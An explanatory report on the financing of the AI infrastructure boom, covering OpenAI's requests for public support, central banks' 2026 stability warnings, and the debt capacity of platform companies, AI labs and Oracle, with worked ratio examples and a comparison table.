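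OpenAI has asked for public support, though it denies wanting a rescue. In a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025, it proposed grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees for the AI sector. It wanted some of this support to go to suppliers of copper, aluminium and other materials (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*).

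"We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that Gizmodo quotes. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. But the proposals in the October letter also covered materials and parts for the electricity grid.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, quickly replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that other companies would replace any that failed. Anonymous officials quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) said there were no plans to consider a backstop. Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the White House for written assurances. She suspected that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the wider economy so that the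 government would have to step in. In January 2026 her office reported that the White House had not answered (*Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026).

Since then the discussion has moved from guarantees to ownership. In June, Axios reported that President Trump was looking into a plan to make the American public a partner in AI companies, an idea Altman had promoted to officials. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. In late September Trump said he would not nationalise the leading labs but "might" take shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

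A government stake in an AI lab would not guarantee anyone's debt. If the government bought new shares, the lab would receive cash that helped it pay its landlords and lenders. If the lab gave the government shares for free, it would receive no cash, but the government would gain a financial reason to prevent it from failing.

Feeley borrows part of his reasoning from Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Karp thinks the labs' liabilities are too large for private markets and that they should ask the government to nationalise them. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the government would not act as a "liability shield" and that the labs must take responsibility for themselves. He was talking about liability for harm, not the labs' debts.

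Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that no technology company is too big to fail, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and technology firms are not comparable to banks. That is a fair argument about OpenAI itself, whose customers could move to a competitor, but it does not cover the lenders. Judge expects the pressure for a rescue to come through them, as in 2020, when the Federal Reserve supported money-market funds. A promise not to save AI companies would not stop the Federal Reserve from supporting funds that had lent to them.

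Taxpayers could also absorb some losses on AI loans without any decision in Washington. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that many private equity firms with large private credit businesses also own life insurers, and he fears that they will place bad AI loans with those insurers. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders up to a limit, but they do not rescue its owners. The funds raise most of their money from the surviving insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct the payments from later taxes, which can shift part of the cost to taxpayers.

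### Keeping pension funds out

In *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls on federal policymakers to stop pension funds and other important institutions from buying or keeping speculative securities linked to data centres. To protect these investors before they lose money, it suggests three methods: forcing them to sell, imposing stricter legal duties on the people who manage the money, or requiring them to report their holdings more fully.

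Hepp's results give the proposal some support, because he expects many of the permanent losses to reach pension plans and endowments through private credit funds. But he also insists that AI infrastructure is "not a single risk category", which is the main objection to a ban. AI Now would force the sale of securities whose collateral depends on data centres, including both a senior bond on a building that Microsoft has leased for 15 years and a junior claim on used chips. Pension funds would lose safe, long-dated income that suits them, but could still own the platform companies' shares, which would fall furthest in a bust.

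Forced sales could also cause the damage the proposal is meant to prevent. Pension funds mostly do not borrow to invest, so they can usually wait for prices to recover. If a law made them all sell at once, prices would fall and lenders that invest with borrowed money would take losses. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule only to new purchases, or by instead imposing stricter duties on managers to check which tenant ultimately pays and whether it can cancel.

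Reporting requirements are the easiest part to defend, because neither side knows exactly who holds the debt. In June 2026 senators introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act, which would require the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, to collect data on AI exposure from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others. According to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the government's council of financial regulators would then have to publish a report on the findings.

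## The view of the central banks

Central banks treat the uncertainty about who holds the debt as a danger in itself. They accept much of Furman's evidence that the banks and the largest borrowers are strong. But they think trouble at one borrower is now more likely to spread to others, because companies finance AI through so many linked deals, many of them hard for outsiders to see. Someone who expects AI to succeed can share this concern, because it is about how well the financial system would withstand a shock.

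The Federal Reserve bases its stability reports on a distinction between shocks and vulnerabilities. A shock is an event that starts the trouble, such as the default of a large AI lab, and the Fed considers shocks very hard to predict. A vulnerability is a weakness that would make the damage worse, such as heavy borrowing by investment funds, and supervisors can monitor it as it grows. The Fed tracks four kinds: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, borrowing by financial firms, and funding that investors could withdraw quickly. When a central bank warns that risks have increased, it may mean only that one of these weaknesses has grown, which can happen years before a shock, or without one ever following.

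### From share prices to hidden links

In late 2025 central banks worried about AI mainly because of share prices. That November the Federal Reserve called asset prices "elevated", but rated the vulnerabilities from business and household debt "moderate" and the banks "sound and resilient". Its market contacts feared that a turn in sentiment about AI could cause "large losses in private and public markets" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) was also concerned about stretched prices in concentrated markets and also thought its banks resilient, according to Finadium's *ECB* (2025). In December the Bank of England judged the prices of many risky assets "materially stretched", particularly those of AI-focused technology companies (Metals Mine's *UK Financial Stability Report*, 2025).

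In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) examined the debt and judged the risks moderate. By June the BIS was comparing the possible damage to credit markets with 2008. The two judgements are compatible, because the economists were assessing the position at the time and the June warning was about the damage a bust could do. But AI companies had also borrowed heavily in between, and borrowing was getting more expensive. In September, the BIS's *Rising financing costs bite into markets* (2026) reported that renewed fears of inflation had raised financing costs, most of all for lower-rated companies and some AI-linked borrowers.

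Officials also began to write about circular financing, in which one company funds another that is also its customer or supplier. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) explains the danger. If a company funded this way gets into trouble, its backers can expect less revenue from it, their investment in it loses value, and the debt raised as part of these deals becomes less secure.

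According to 樊, the Fed's rating of business and household debt remained moderate in November 2026, even after the year's surge in AI borrowing. The rating covers everything that American businesses and households owe, and business debt as a whole was still falling relative to the size of the economy, so a rapid build-up in one industry can leave the rating unchanged. Officials' concern did shift from the price of AI shares to the connections between AI companies and their lenders.

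### The verdicts of November 2026

In its report of 13 November, the Fed again found the banks sound, with capital close to record levels, and rated funding risks moderate. Its new concern was the links between companies that build data centres, public bond markets, private lenders and project vehicles, which it described as a vulnerability that needs close monitoring, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*.

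The Fed thinks circular financing and guarantees could either reduce or increase the risk to financial stability. If a small data-centre operator fails, a platform company that has guaranteed its debts may absorb the loss before it reaches the wider financial system. But the guarantee also exposes the platform company to far larger losses in a downturn than its balance sheet shows. Which effect matters more probably depends on how bad the downturn is. A platform company can easily cover one failed project, but many failures at once would probably coincide with a fall in its own cloud revenue.

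The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published a few days later, describes an outlook "clouded by risks from AI valuations, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions". It calls AI financing opaque because the companies own stakes in one another and promise to buy from and fund one another. In the foreword, ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić adds that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is for AI.

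Vujčić does not expect euro-area banks to lose much directly if AI assets fall in price. They could lose money indirectly through their close ties with investment funds and other non-bank firms, but he considers them "strongly positioned to absorb shocks", with ample capital and cash. European investors are becoming more exposed, however, because the large American technology companies now sell more bonds in euros. The ECB examines this trend in a separate analysis.

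The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gave the bluntest description of the three. Its policy committee called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this makes it increasingly likely that stress in one area will spread to another. The committee was especially concerned that several problems could occur at once. Energy prices and interest rates have risen, and many governments are deep in debt, which leaves them less able to respond to a crisis. Companies that borrow to build data centres may be adding to the pressure, because they compete with governments for the same savings and may push up interest rates worldwide.

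The same committee reported that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. Besides the fall in AI shares, it cited hedge funds that had borrowed to buy French government bonds and then cut their positions, which seems to have pushed up France's borrowing costs. British government bonds still traded normally, and the gap between their buying and selling prices stayed within its usual range. Heavily indebted investors therefore worsened price falls in both AI shares and French government bonds in the second half of 2026 without causing much trouble elsewhere. This is good evidence of resilience to shocks of this size, though neither episode involved large defaults.

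### What the Fed's survey shows

The most widely reported number in the Fed's report reflects the views of market contacts outside the central bank. In September and October 2026, Fed staff asked 23 of these contacts which risks to financial stability they considered most important. About 87% named AI, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The share had been 9% in spring 2025, 30% that autumn and 50% in the May 2026 report.

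Of the 23 contacts, 20 (87%) named AI, and each person counts for more than four percentage points. The May percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests a panel of about 20, about ten of whom named AI. The rise is too large to come from one or two people changing their minds. It was also not a reaction to November's fall in technology shares, because the contacts answered before the fall.

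The survey is much weaker evidence about AI debt in particular. The contacts' worries about AI included cyberattacks and a slowdown in AI profits as well as complex financing, so the 87% counts people who feared AI-assisted hacking along with those who feared data-centre loans. Contacts could also name a risk without thinking it likely or the worst. The headline of International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) goes too far, because the contacts named AI most often but judged that cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the most severe consequences.

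The answers also tend to follow the news. In autumn 2024, US government debt topped the list among 24 contacts, according to investingLive's *Fed* (2024). Policy uncertainty topped it a year later. Nobody in the autumn 2025 survey named an oil shock, but 70% did the following spring, when conflict in the Middle East was disrupting energy markets. The survey is a reasonable guide to what well-informed people in the markets are watching, but it is poor at predicting what will happen next.

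By Furman's reasoning, the 87% is partly good news, because lenders who see a risk charge more for it. But hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013, so the most indebted investors had not yet cut their risk much despite the widespread worry.

### Barr on opacity and forced selling

In a speech in Milan three days after the report, Fed governor Michael Barr gave a fuller account of how AI losses might spread. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that he began with commitments that do not appear as debt, such as energy contracts, long leases and guarantees of what a building or chip will sell for. The Fed puts their maximum value above $3 trillion, and they have grown faster than recorded debt. Barr argued that as these arrangements become more complicated, investors may find it harder to identify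 who would bear the losses.

For example, suppose ten funds have lent to data centres and a default will cost one of them $500 million. If everyone knows which fund it is, the other nine can borrow as before. If nobody knows, banks may charge all ten more or stop lending to them until the facts come out, so one fund's loss restricts credit to nine sound funds.

Hepp saw an advantage in some of the same opacity, because lenders have time to renegotiate loans that rarely trade. Both arguments can be right, depending on who funds the lender. A pension fund can wait while a borrower recovers, but a fund that must renew its own loans every month has to convince its creditors that it is sound, and opacity makes that harder.

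Barr was less concerned about direct losses on AI loans, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have strong capital. He worried more about hedge funds that would have to sell quickly after a sharp fall in prices. Such a fund faces the same pressure as the finance company with $50 billion of loans described earlier, but a fall in prices is enough to cause it, even if no borrower defaults. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own money and $4 billion borrowed, and its lenders let it hold at most $5 of assets for each $1 of its own. A 5% fall in prices costs it a quarter of its own money and forces it to sell $1 billion of assets. If many funds do the same and prices fall another 4%, it must sell $600 million more.

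November's sell-off only partly supports him, because it stopped before doing much damage elsewhere. His argument about opacity had not been tested in the same way, because no large AI borrower had defaulted by then. He also mentioned dangers from the use of AI in finance, including one that could speed up a sell-off. If many traders rely on AI models that react in similar ways, they may all sell at once.

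Barr added that disappointing returns on AI could slow the economy by reducing consumer spending as well as investment. But he expects that AI could raise productivity and living standards, and did not treat the boom as a mistake.

### What supervisors propose

Supervisors first need better information to judge the risk. The Fed has started to publish its own estimates of off-balance-sheet commitments and of the largest banks' exposure to the companies and funds involved, which it puts at nearly $1 trillion (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026)). Barr wants banks to keep monitoring their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions. That would help with hedge funds, which borrow from banks, but would reveal little about an insurer that has bought a project vehicle's bonds with its own money.

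Fed staff also model scenarios, working out how a plausible shock would spread through the financial system given its present weaknesses. An AI scenario might start with a fall in computing prices and trace the effects from specialist cloud companies to their lenders, and then to the banks that fund those lenders. The results are only as reliable as the information about who owes what to whom, so scenario modelling depends on disclosure.

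The ECB wants new rules for non-bank finance and argues that the whole framework needs a "macroprudential lens", meaning that rules should protect the financial system as well as each firm. A regulator might check, for example, that a fund could sell a tenth of its assets within a week to repay investors who leave. Funds that each pass this test alone could all fail it if they tried to sell similar bonds in the same week. The ECB supervises banks, so it can press for such rules but must rely on lawmakers and other regulators to introduce them.

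Central banks' interest rates may matter more in the short term than any of these measures. The ECB notes that major central banks have been raising rates to contain inflation, and Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that some Fed policymakers raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December. Such a rise would barely affect Amazon but could greatly affect a specialist cloud company that must soon refinance. To contain inflation, central banks may have to put pressure on the borrowers they worry about.

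The Bank of England also eased its capital requirements for banks in November, the same month it warned about AI finance. It said it did so because British banks had proved resilient and the outcome of its capital review would support sustainable growth. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which takes the first losses. With £13 billion of capital, a bank can lend £100 billion if the requirement is 13%, but about £108 billion if it is 12%. If 5% of the loans then go bad, the bank's capital falls to about 8.4% of its remaining loans in the first case and 7.4% in the second.

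Barr had argued against similar easing in the United States in June, warning that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could create a credit "sugar high", a burst of lending that encourages excessive risk-taking (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*). His criticism also applies to Britain, because the Bank of England says that heavily indebted investors could pass stress back to the banks that finance them. The Bank can answer that British banks came through a difficult year well and that businesses need credit. But it reduced the protection against losses that it requires of banks while warning that stress had become more likely to spread.

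## Why platform companies can borrow more than loss-making AI firms

People on every side agree that the largest technology companies can carry far more debt than other firms in the industry, but they disagree about how long that will last if the borrowing continues. A borrower's debt capacity is the amount it can owe before lenders refuse more or charge sharply higher rates. Nobody publishes this limit, and a company may discover it only when a bond sale goes badly.

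### What sets the limit

Lenders look first at the income a borrower already has. If a business has earned money through several recessions, lenders can estimate how far its earnings could fall and lend against that low figure instead of a forecast. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet (2026), Google's advertising, subscription and device businesses made an operating profit of $39.5 billion. The cloud business, which sells computing power and AI services, made another $8.8 billion. Shared AI research and experimental ventures cost $7.6 billion, which left about $40.8 billion for the whole company. Without the cloud profit, Alphabet would still have earned $32 billion that quarter.

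Assets matter because a lender can sell them if the borrower's income fails. A warehouse near a large city suits many tenants and may fetch most of its original price after ten years, whereas a six-year-old AI chip may be worth almost nothing. The technical equipment and buildings Alphabet was using in June 2026 had cost it $247 billion, and servers and network equipment made up about 60% of that. But Alphabet's bonds are unsecured, so their holders cannot seize these assets.

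The date of repayment can matter as much as the amount, because a company with little to repay soon can wait out a bad year in the bond market. Alphabet had about $101 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, of which only $2 billion was due within a year. Some of the sterling bonds it sold in 2026 run until 2126. Most of the bonds that other platform companies sold in 2025 also had terms of more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

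Rating agencies weigh all this when they rate a borrower. The rating also affects debt capacity directly, because a company that falls below investment grade loses many of its lenders when it most needs them. Lenders also want to know how quickly a borrower could cut spending if its income fell, which is harder to judge than it used to be.

### Why young firms sell shares instead

A hypothetical start-up needs $100 million. It has a 30% chance of being worth $1 billion in a few years and a 70% chance of failing, in which case its equipment will sell for $20 million. On average it will be worth $314 million, so it is a good investment. But a lender who charges 10% gets back $110 million if the firm succeeds and $20 million if it fails, or $47 million on average, and so expects to lose more than half the loan. An investor who instead pays $100 million for 40% of the shares gets $400 million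 if the firm succeeds and $8 million if it fails, or about $126 million on average. Buying shares is profitable on average and lending is not, because the lender earns only interest if the firm succeeds but still loses most of the loan if it fails.

The lender could break even on paper by demanding $287 million if the firm succeeds. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained in 1981 why lenders usually refuse such loans instead of raising the rate. Careful borrowers turn down loans at very high rates, which leaves the lender with the reckless ones. A high rate also encourages the remaining borrowers to take bigger gambles, because a modest success would leave them nothing after repaying the loan.

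Heavy debt can harm the young firm too. The economist Stewart Myers showed in 1977 that a firm with too much debt may turn down good projects. If a firm owes $100 million and has assets worth $60 million, its owners will not spend $10 million of their own money on a project that returns $25 million, because the lenders would have a claim on all of the resulting $85 million. This matters most to a firm whose value lies mainly in things it has yet to build.

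AI labs fit the theory closely. Their most valuable assets are trained models, software and the knowledge of their staff, which make poor collateral. Lenders cannot seize employees' knowledge, and a competitor's new release can reduce a model's value within months. The labs have covered most of their losses by selling shares. When lenders finance their data centres, a stronger company often backs the payments, as Google and Broadcom do for Anthropic.

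The difference between lenders and shareholders may also explain a puzzle that Aldasoro and colleagues raised. Private lenders charge AI firms about the same interest as other borrowers, which implies average risk, but AI companies' share prices imply enormous profits. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. Both prices could be right, because a firm with a small chance of enormous success can have expensive shares and only an ordinary ability to repay a loan, although this would not make the loans safe.

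### Two ratios and two invented companies

Lenders commonly use two ratios to compare borrowers. Debt to EBITDA is what a company owes divided by its yearly EBITDA, so a ratio of 2 means it owes two years of those earnings. Interest coverage is yearly EBITDA divided by the yearly interest bill, so a coverage of 10 means the company earns ten times what it must pay in interest.

Company P is a hypothetical platform company with EBITDA of $150 billion a year and debt of $100 billion at 5% interest. Its ratio of debt to EBITDA is 0.67, and its EBITDA covers its $5 billion of annual interest 30 times. Suppose it borrows another $100 billion at the same rate to build data centres, and its EBITDA then halves to $75 billion. Debt to EBITDA rises to 2.67 and interest coverage falls to 7.5 times. Shareholders would suffer badly, but most lenders would still consider Company P a sound borrower.

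Company L is an AI lab with EBITDA of minus $40 billion, so its ratios have no useful meaning. If it borrows $100 billion at 10%, it owes another $10 billion a year in interest and needs $50 billion a year from investors to stay open. If it uses the loan to cover that shortfall instead, the money runs out in two years and it still owes $100 billion. To reach the coverage of 7.5 that Company P had after its earnings halved, Company L would need EBITDA of $75 billion, an improvement of $115 billion a year.

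The ratios make Company P look safer than it is because they leave out the wear on equipment in its new data centres. If depreciation is $60 billion a year, subtracting it from the company's reduced earnings leaves $15 billion, which covers the interest 1.5 times instead of 7.5. The company could put off replacing old chips for a year or two, but its cloud customers would eventually leave for providers with faster chips.

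Alphabet resembles Company P before Company P's earnings fell. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operating income plus depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) was about $95 billion, or roughly $190 billion a year. It paid about $2.4 billion of interest in those six months, including interest it counted as a construction cost, so its EBITDA covered its interest about 39 times. The bonds it sold in the third quarter brought its debt to almost $130 billion, about 0.7 times its yearly EBITDA.

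But *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's depreciation reached $8.4 billion in the third quarter, 49% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure over the latest twelve months was about $160 billion. If 60% of that bought servers that last six years and the rest bought buildings that last 30, it will add about $18 billion a year to depreciation. Even if the new data centres earned nothing, this would lower Alphabet's operating income by only about a ninth, but Alphabet plans similar spending for several years.

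### How the five companies compare

The table shows each company's finances for its financial year ending in 2025, before most of the borrowing of 2026. Microsoft's year ended in June and Oracle's in May. The Alphabet figures combine Rijo's with the company's own, and the Meta figures come from Meta (2026). The other figures come from the companies' annual accounts, and Amazon's capital expenditure is net of asset sales and incentives. Amounts are in billions of dollars, debt excludes leases, and the ratings are S&P's at the end of 2025.

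| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Debt | S&P rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 136.2 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 43 | AAA |
| Alphabet | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 49 | AA+ |
| Amazon | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 66 | AA |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 59 | AA− |
| Oracle | 20.8 | 21.2 | −0.4 | 93 | BBB |

Microsoft and Alphabet each had debt equal to about four months of operating cash flow, and Amazon and Meta each had about six months' worth. Oracle's debt equaled nearly four and a half years of its operating cash flow.

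Economists often treat these five companies as one group. Aldasoro and colleagues, for example, found that the five had long owed less relative to their assets than other American firms. Their average is weighted by assets, so it barely reflects the much heavier borrowing of Oracle, the smallest of the five.

Debt as a share of assets can also look better for reasons unrelated to the ability to repay. Alphabet's total assets rose from $595 billion at the end of 2025 to just over $1 trillion in September 2026. In the first half of 2026, the company recorded $136 billion of mostly unrealised net gains on shares it owned, chiefly in SpaceX and a private company it does not name. Without those gains, its debt would be about 15% of assets instead of 13%, still a low share. But shares that have risen in an AI boom could fall in a bust, and the ratio would then worsen as the company's income fell.

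### Where the strength is thinning

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $46 billion more on capital projects than their operations generated in cash. Amazon accounted for $35 billion of this. The shortfalls at Alphabet and Meta are more significant because both companies had plenty of cash left after capital spending a year earlier.

Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash in the quarter, and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Some of the shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine in July and put $3.2 billion into inventory that quarter, when it had begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion.

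The next quarter will probably be worse. Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to carry out its 2026 plan, according to Rijo. If its operations bring in $50 billion, free cash flow for the whole year will be between minus $18 billion and minus $28 billion, compared with plus $73 billion in 2025.

Alphabet's profits are still growing. Google Cloud revenue doubled from a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and operating income rose 30%. But growth is slowing in the older advertising business, the main source of the cash. Clicks on ads in Google's search engine and other services rose 13% in the second quarter but only 8% in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The price per click rose 4%. One slower quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but lenders have more reason to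 watch these figures now that Alphabet has already spent the cash.

Alphabet has also started to sell shares. It said in an investor presentation that it would pay for its investments with operating cash flow, debt and a share offering. In the third quarter, it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds, and bought back no shares. The share sale benefits Alphabet's lenders because the company never has to repay the new shareholders, who take losses before lenders do.

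Meta's position has weakened in more ways. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter but its costs rose 68%, so its operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the pressure on profit to billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as AI spending. The AI spending will continue every quarter, though the settlements may not. Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the quarter, and it raised the lower end of its 2026 plan to $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

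Meta's long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Meta (2026). Over the same six months, its cash and securities in excess of that debt fell from about $23 billion to less than $7 billion. At an assumed 5%, interest on the debt would be about $4.2 billion a year, which operating income would cover about 12 times even at the reduced third-quarter level. Meta can afford its current debt, so the concern is how much more it will borrow. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) describes a filing to shareholders that refers to a potential need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. If Meta raised $300 billion of that as debt at 5% and its earnings stayed at the third-quarter level, operating income would cover its total interest less than three times.

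S&P's negative outlook on Meta therefore looks reasonable, although Meta would need to fall seven steps from AA− to lose its investment grade.

### Why Oracle is the weakest of the five

Oracle still earns steady fees from its database software, but it has much less income than the other four companies and is trying to build on a similar scale. In its financial year to May 2025, it earned about $24 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) and paid about $3.6 billion of interest. Its debt was 3.9 times its EBITDA, and its interest coverage was less than 7. These ratios are worse than Company P's after its debt had doubled and its earnings had halved, and Oracle's largest AI projects had not yet got under way.

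Oracle is rated BBB, so a two-step downgrade would take it below investment grade, and it would lose many of its usual lenders. A company in that position would be expected to raise more equity, and Oracle has. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it by selling shares and securities that convert into shares.

Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI, which still needs investors' cash to pay its bills. If Amazon lost OpenAI as a customer, its shops and the rest of its cloud business would still cover its interest many times over. Oracle's database business earns enough to pay the interest on its existing debt, but it could not also cover the rent and loan payments on large data centres that had lost their tenant.

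Investors became more confident in October 2026 that Oracle could fund its plans. Part of the reason may be that other companies have taken on the borrowing, including the construction debt for leased sites that banks struggled to pass on. Oracle does not owe that money directly, but the rent it pays is supposed to repay the debt.

### What lenders charge

Alphabet, one of the strongest borrowers, sold $20 billion of dollar bonds in the first quarter of 2026, with an average term of 15 years and an average interest rate of 4.80%. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds pay 9.6% and now yield about 15%. On $10 billion of debt, Alphabet would pay $480 million a year in interest and CoreWeave $960 million, or about $1.5 billion at the current yield. A specialist cloud company that borrows at CoreWeave's rates has to earn much more from each chip than Alphabet does, though both sell computing power to similar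 customers.

Alphabet has also borrowed in several other currencies, and 61% of the new bonds it sold in the first half of the year were not in dollars. The average rate was 3.90% in euros, 2.65% in yen and 1.06% in Swiss francs. These rates mostly reflect lower interest rates in those currencies rather than lower credit risk. Borrowing in many markets lets a company sell a lot of debt without exhausting demand in any one of them, but it is also a sign of how much money the company needs.

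Investors valued Alphabet's bonds at $94.9 billion in June, about 5% less than the $99.4 billion it must eventually repay. About $9 billion of the bonds date from 2020 and pay between 0.80% and 2.25%, far less than new bonds, so investors will buy them today only at a lower price. The discount is not evidence that investors doubt Alphabet's credit.

The prices of credit default swaps, which insure debt against default, measure investors' fear of default more directly. BIS found that the cost of insuring platform companies' debt had risen by March 2026, especially for companies with lower ratings, as companies sold more bonds and investors became less sure that the projects would pay off. By autumn, insuring Oracle's debt cost about 3% a year, compared with about 12% for CoreWeave. The cost for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had reached record highs.

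A swap price can rise even when default has not become more likely. A bank that has promised Oracle a large loan may buy swaps as insurance, and many such purchases push up the price. The ranking of companies by swap price is more informative than the price level, and it follows their credit ratings closely, with Oracle far above the other platform companies and CoreWeave far above Oracle.

### Whether a platform company can simply stop

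The reassuring view depends on platform companies being able to cut spending before their debts become a problem. Building in stages used to make that fairly easy. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus and goes in last, so a company that cancelled while the buildings were still under construction could save most of the money.

Companies now commit to buying equipment much earlier. Alphabet had signed contracts for $811 billion of future purchases by the end of June 2026, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026). The purchases include chips, data centres, electricity and rights to video content. Rijo puts the total at $924 billion by the end of September, excluding leases that had not yet started. Most of Alphabet's long-term commitments are supply agreements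 that reserve factory capacity for equipment and parts it has not yet received.

About $201 billion of the $811 billion falls due within a year, roughly as much as the $195 billion to $205 billion Alphabet planned for capital expenditure in all of 2026. Some of the payments are not capital expenditure, because the contracts also cover electricity, videos and parts for systems that Alphabet will sell to customers. If three-quarters of the payments are capital expenditure, Alphabet must still spend about $150 billion. It could cut next year's capital expenditure to about a quarter below the 2026 level, but could not halve it without breaking or renegotiating contracts.

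Alphabet could survive such a year. Its operations brought in about $180 billion over the latest twelve months. If that fell by a third to $120 billion while $150 billion of spending was unavoidable, it would be $30 billion short. In June it had $242.5 billion of cash and short-term investments, enough to cover a gap of that size for several years, though this included some listed shares that might lose value in a bust.

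The later years are harder to assess. Alphabet expects to complete most of its supply and content contracts by 2030. If the $811 billion fell due evenly by then, Alphabet would owe about $180 billion a year, as much as its operating cash flow today. This is an upper limit on the burden, because some energy contracts run until 2054 and operating cash flow is already net of what Alphabet pays for power and content. Cash flow has also been growing, by 13% in the first nine months of 2026. Still, Alphabet will need strong growth or new financing to meet these commitments and pay for anything else it wants to build.

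Meta has less room to cut spending. A note in its accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), lists about $238 billion in non-cancelable contracts at the end of March, excluding leases that had not yet begun. That is slightly more than twice its 2025 operating cash flow. Some of the payments are far off, so the total does not show how much Meta could cut next year, but it rules out a quick return to the spending of a few years ago.

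A buyer may still be able to renegotiate a contract it cannot cancel. A chipmaker would rather deliver late, or accept a fee, than sue one of its largest customers. Alphabet could also resell some of the equipment, although buyers would pay little if every platform company were cutting back at once. Energy contracts are less flexible, because many of Alphabet's require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, and to pay substantial fees if it leaves early. Any spending the platform companies avoided would be lost revenue for their suppliers, some of which have debts of their own.

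## What the AI labs and specialist cloud companies earn and owe

The AI labs have also promised to buy far more computing power than they use today, but they have no advertising or retail business to pay for it if AI earns less than expected. Outsiders pieced together the labs' finances from leaks until October 2026, when Anthropic had to publish its accounts in the prospectus for its share sale. OpenAI is still private, so most figures about it come from reporters' documents and sources.

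### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, but fell from $1.50 to about $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including share pay, the loss was $13.5 billion.

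Lenders care more about cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash payments exceed its receipts. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February forecast $25 billion for 2026. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the $45 billion forecast implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three.

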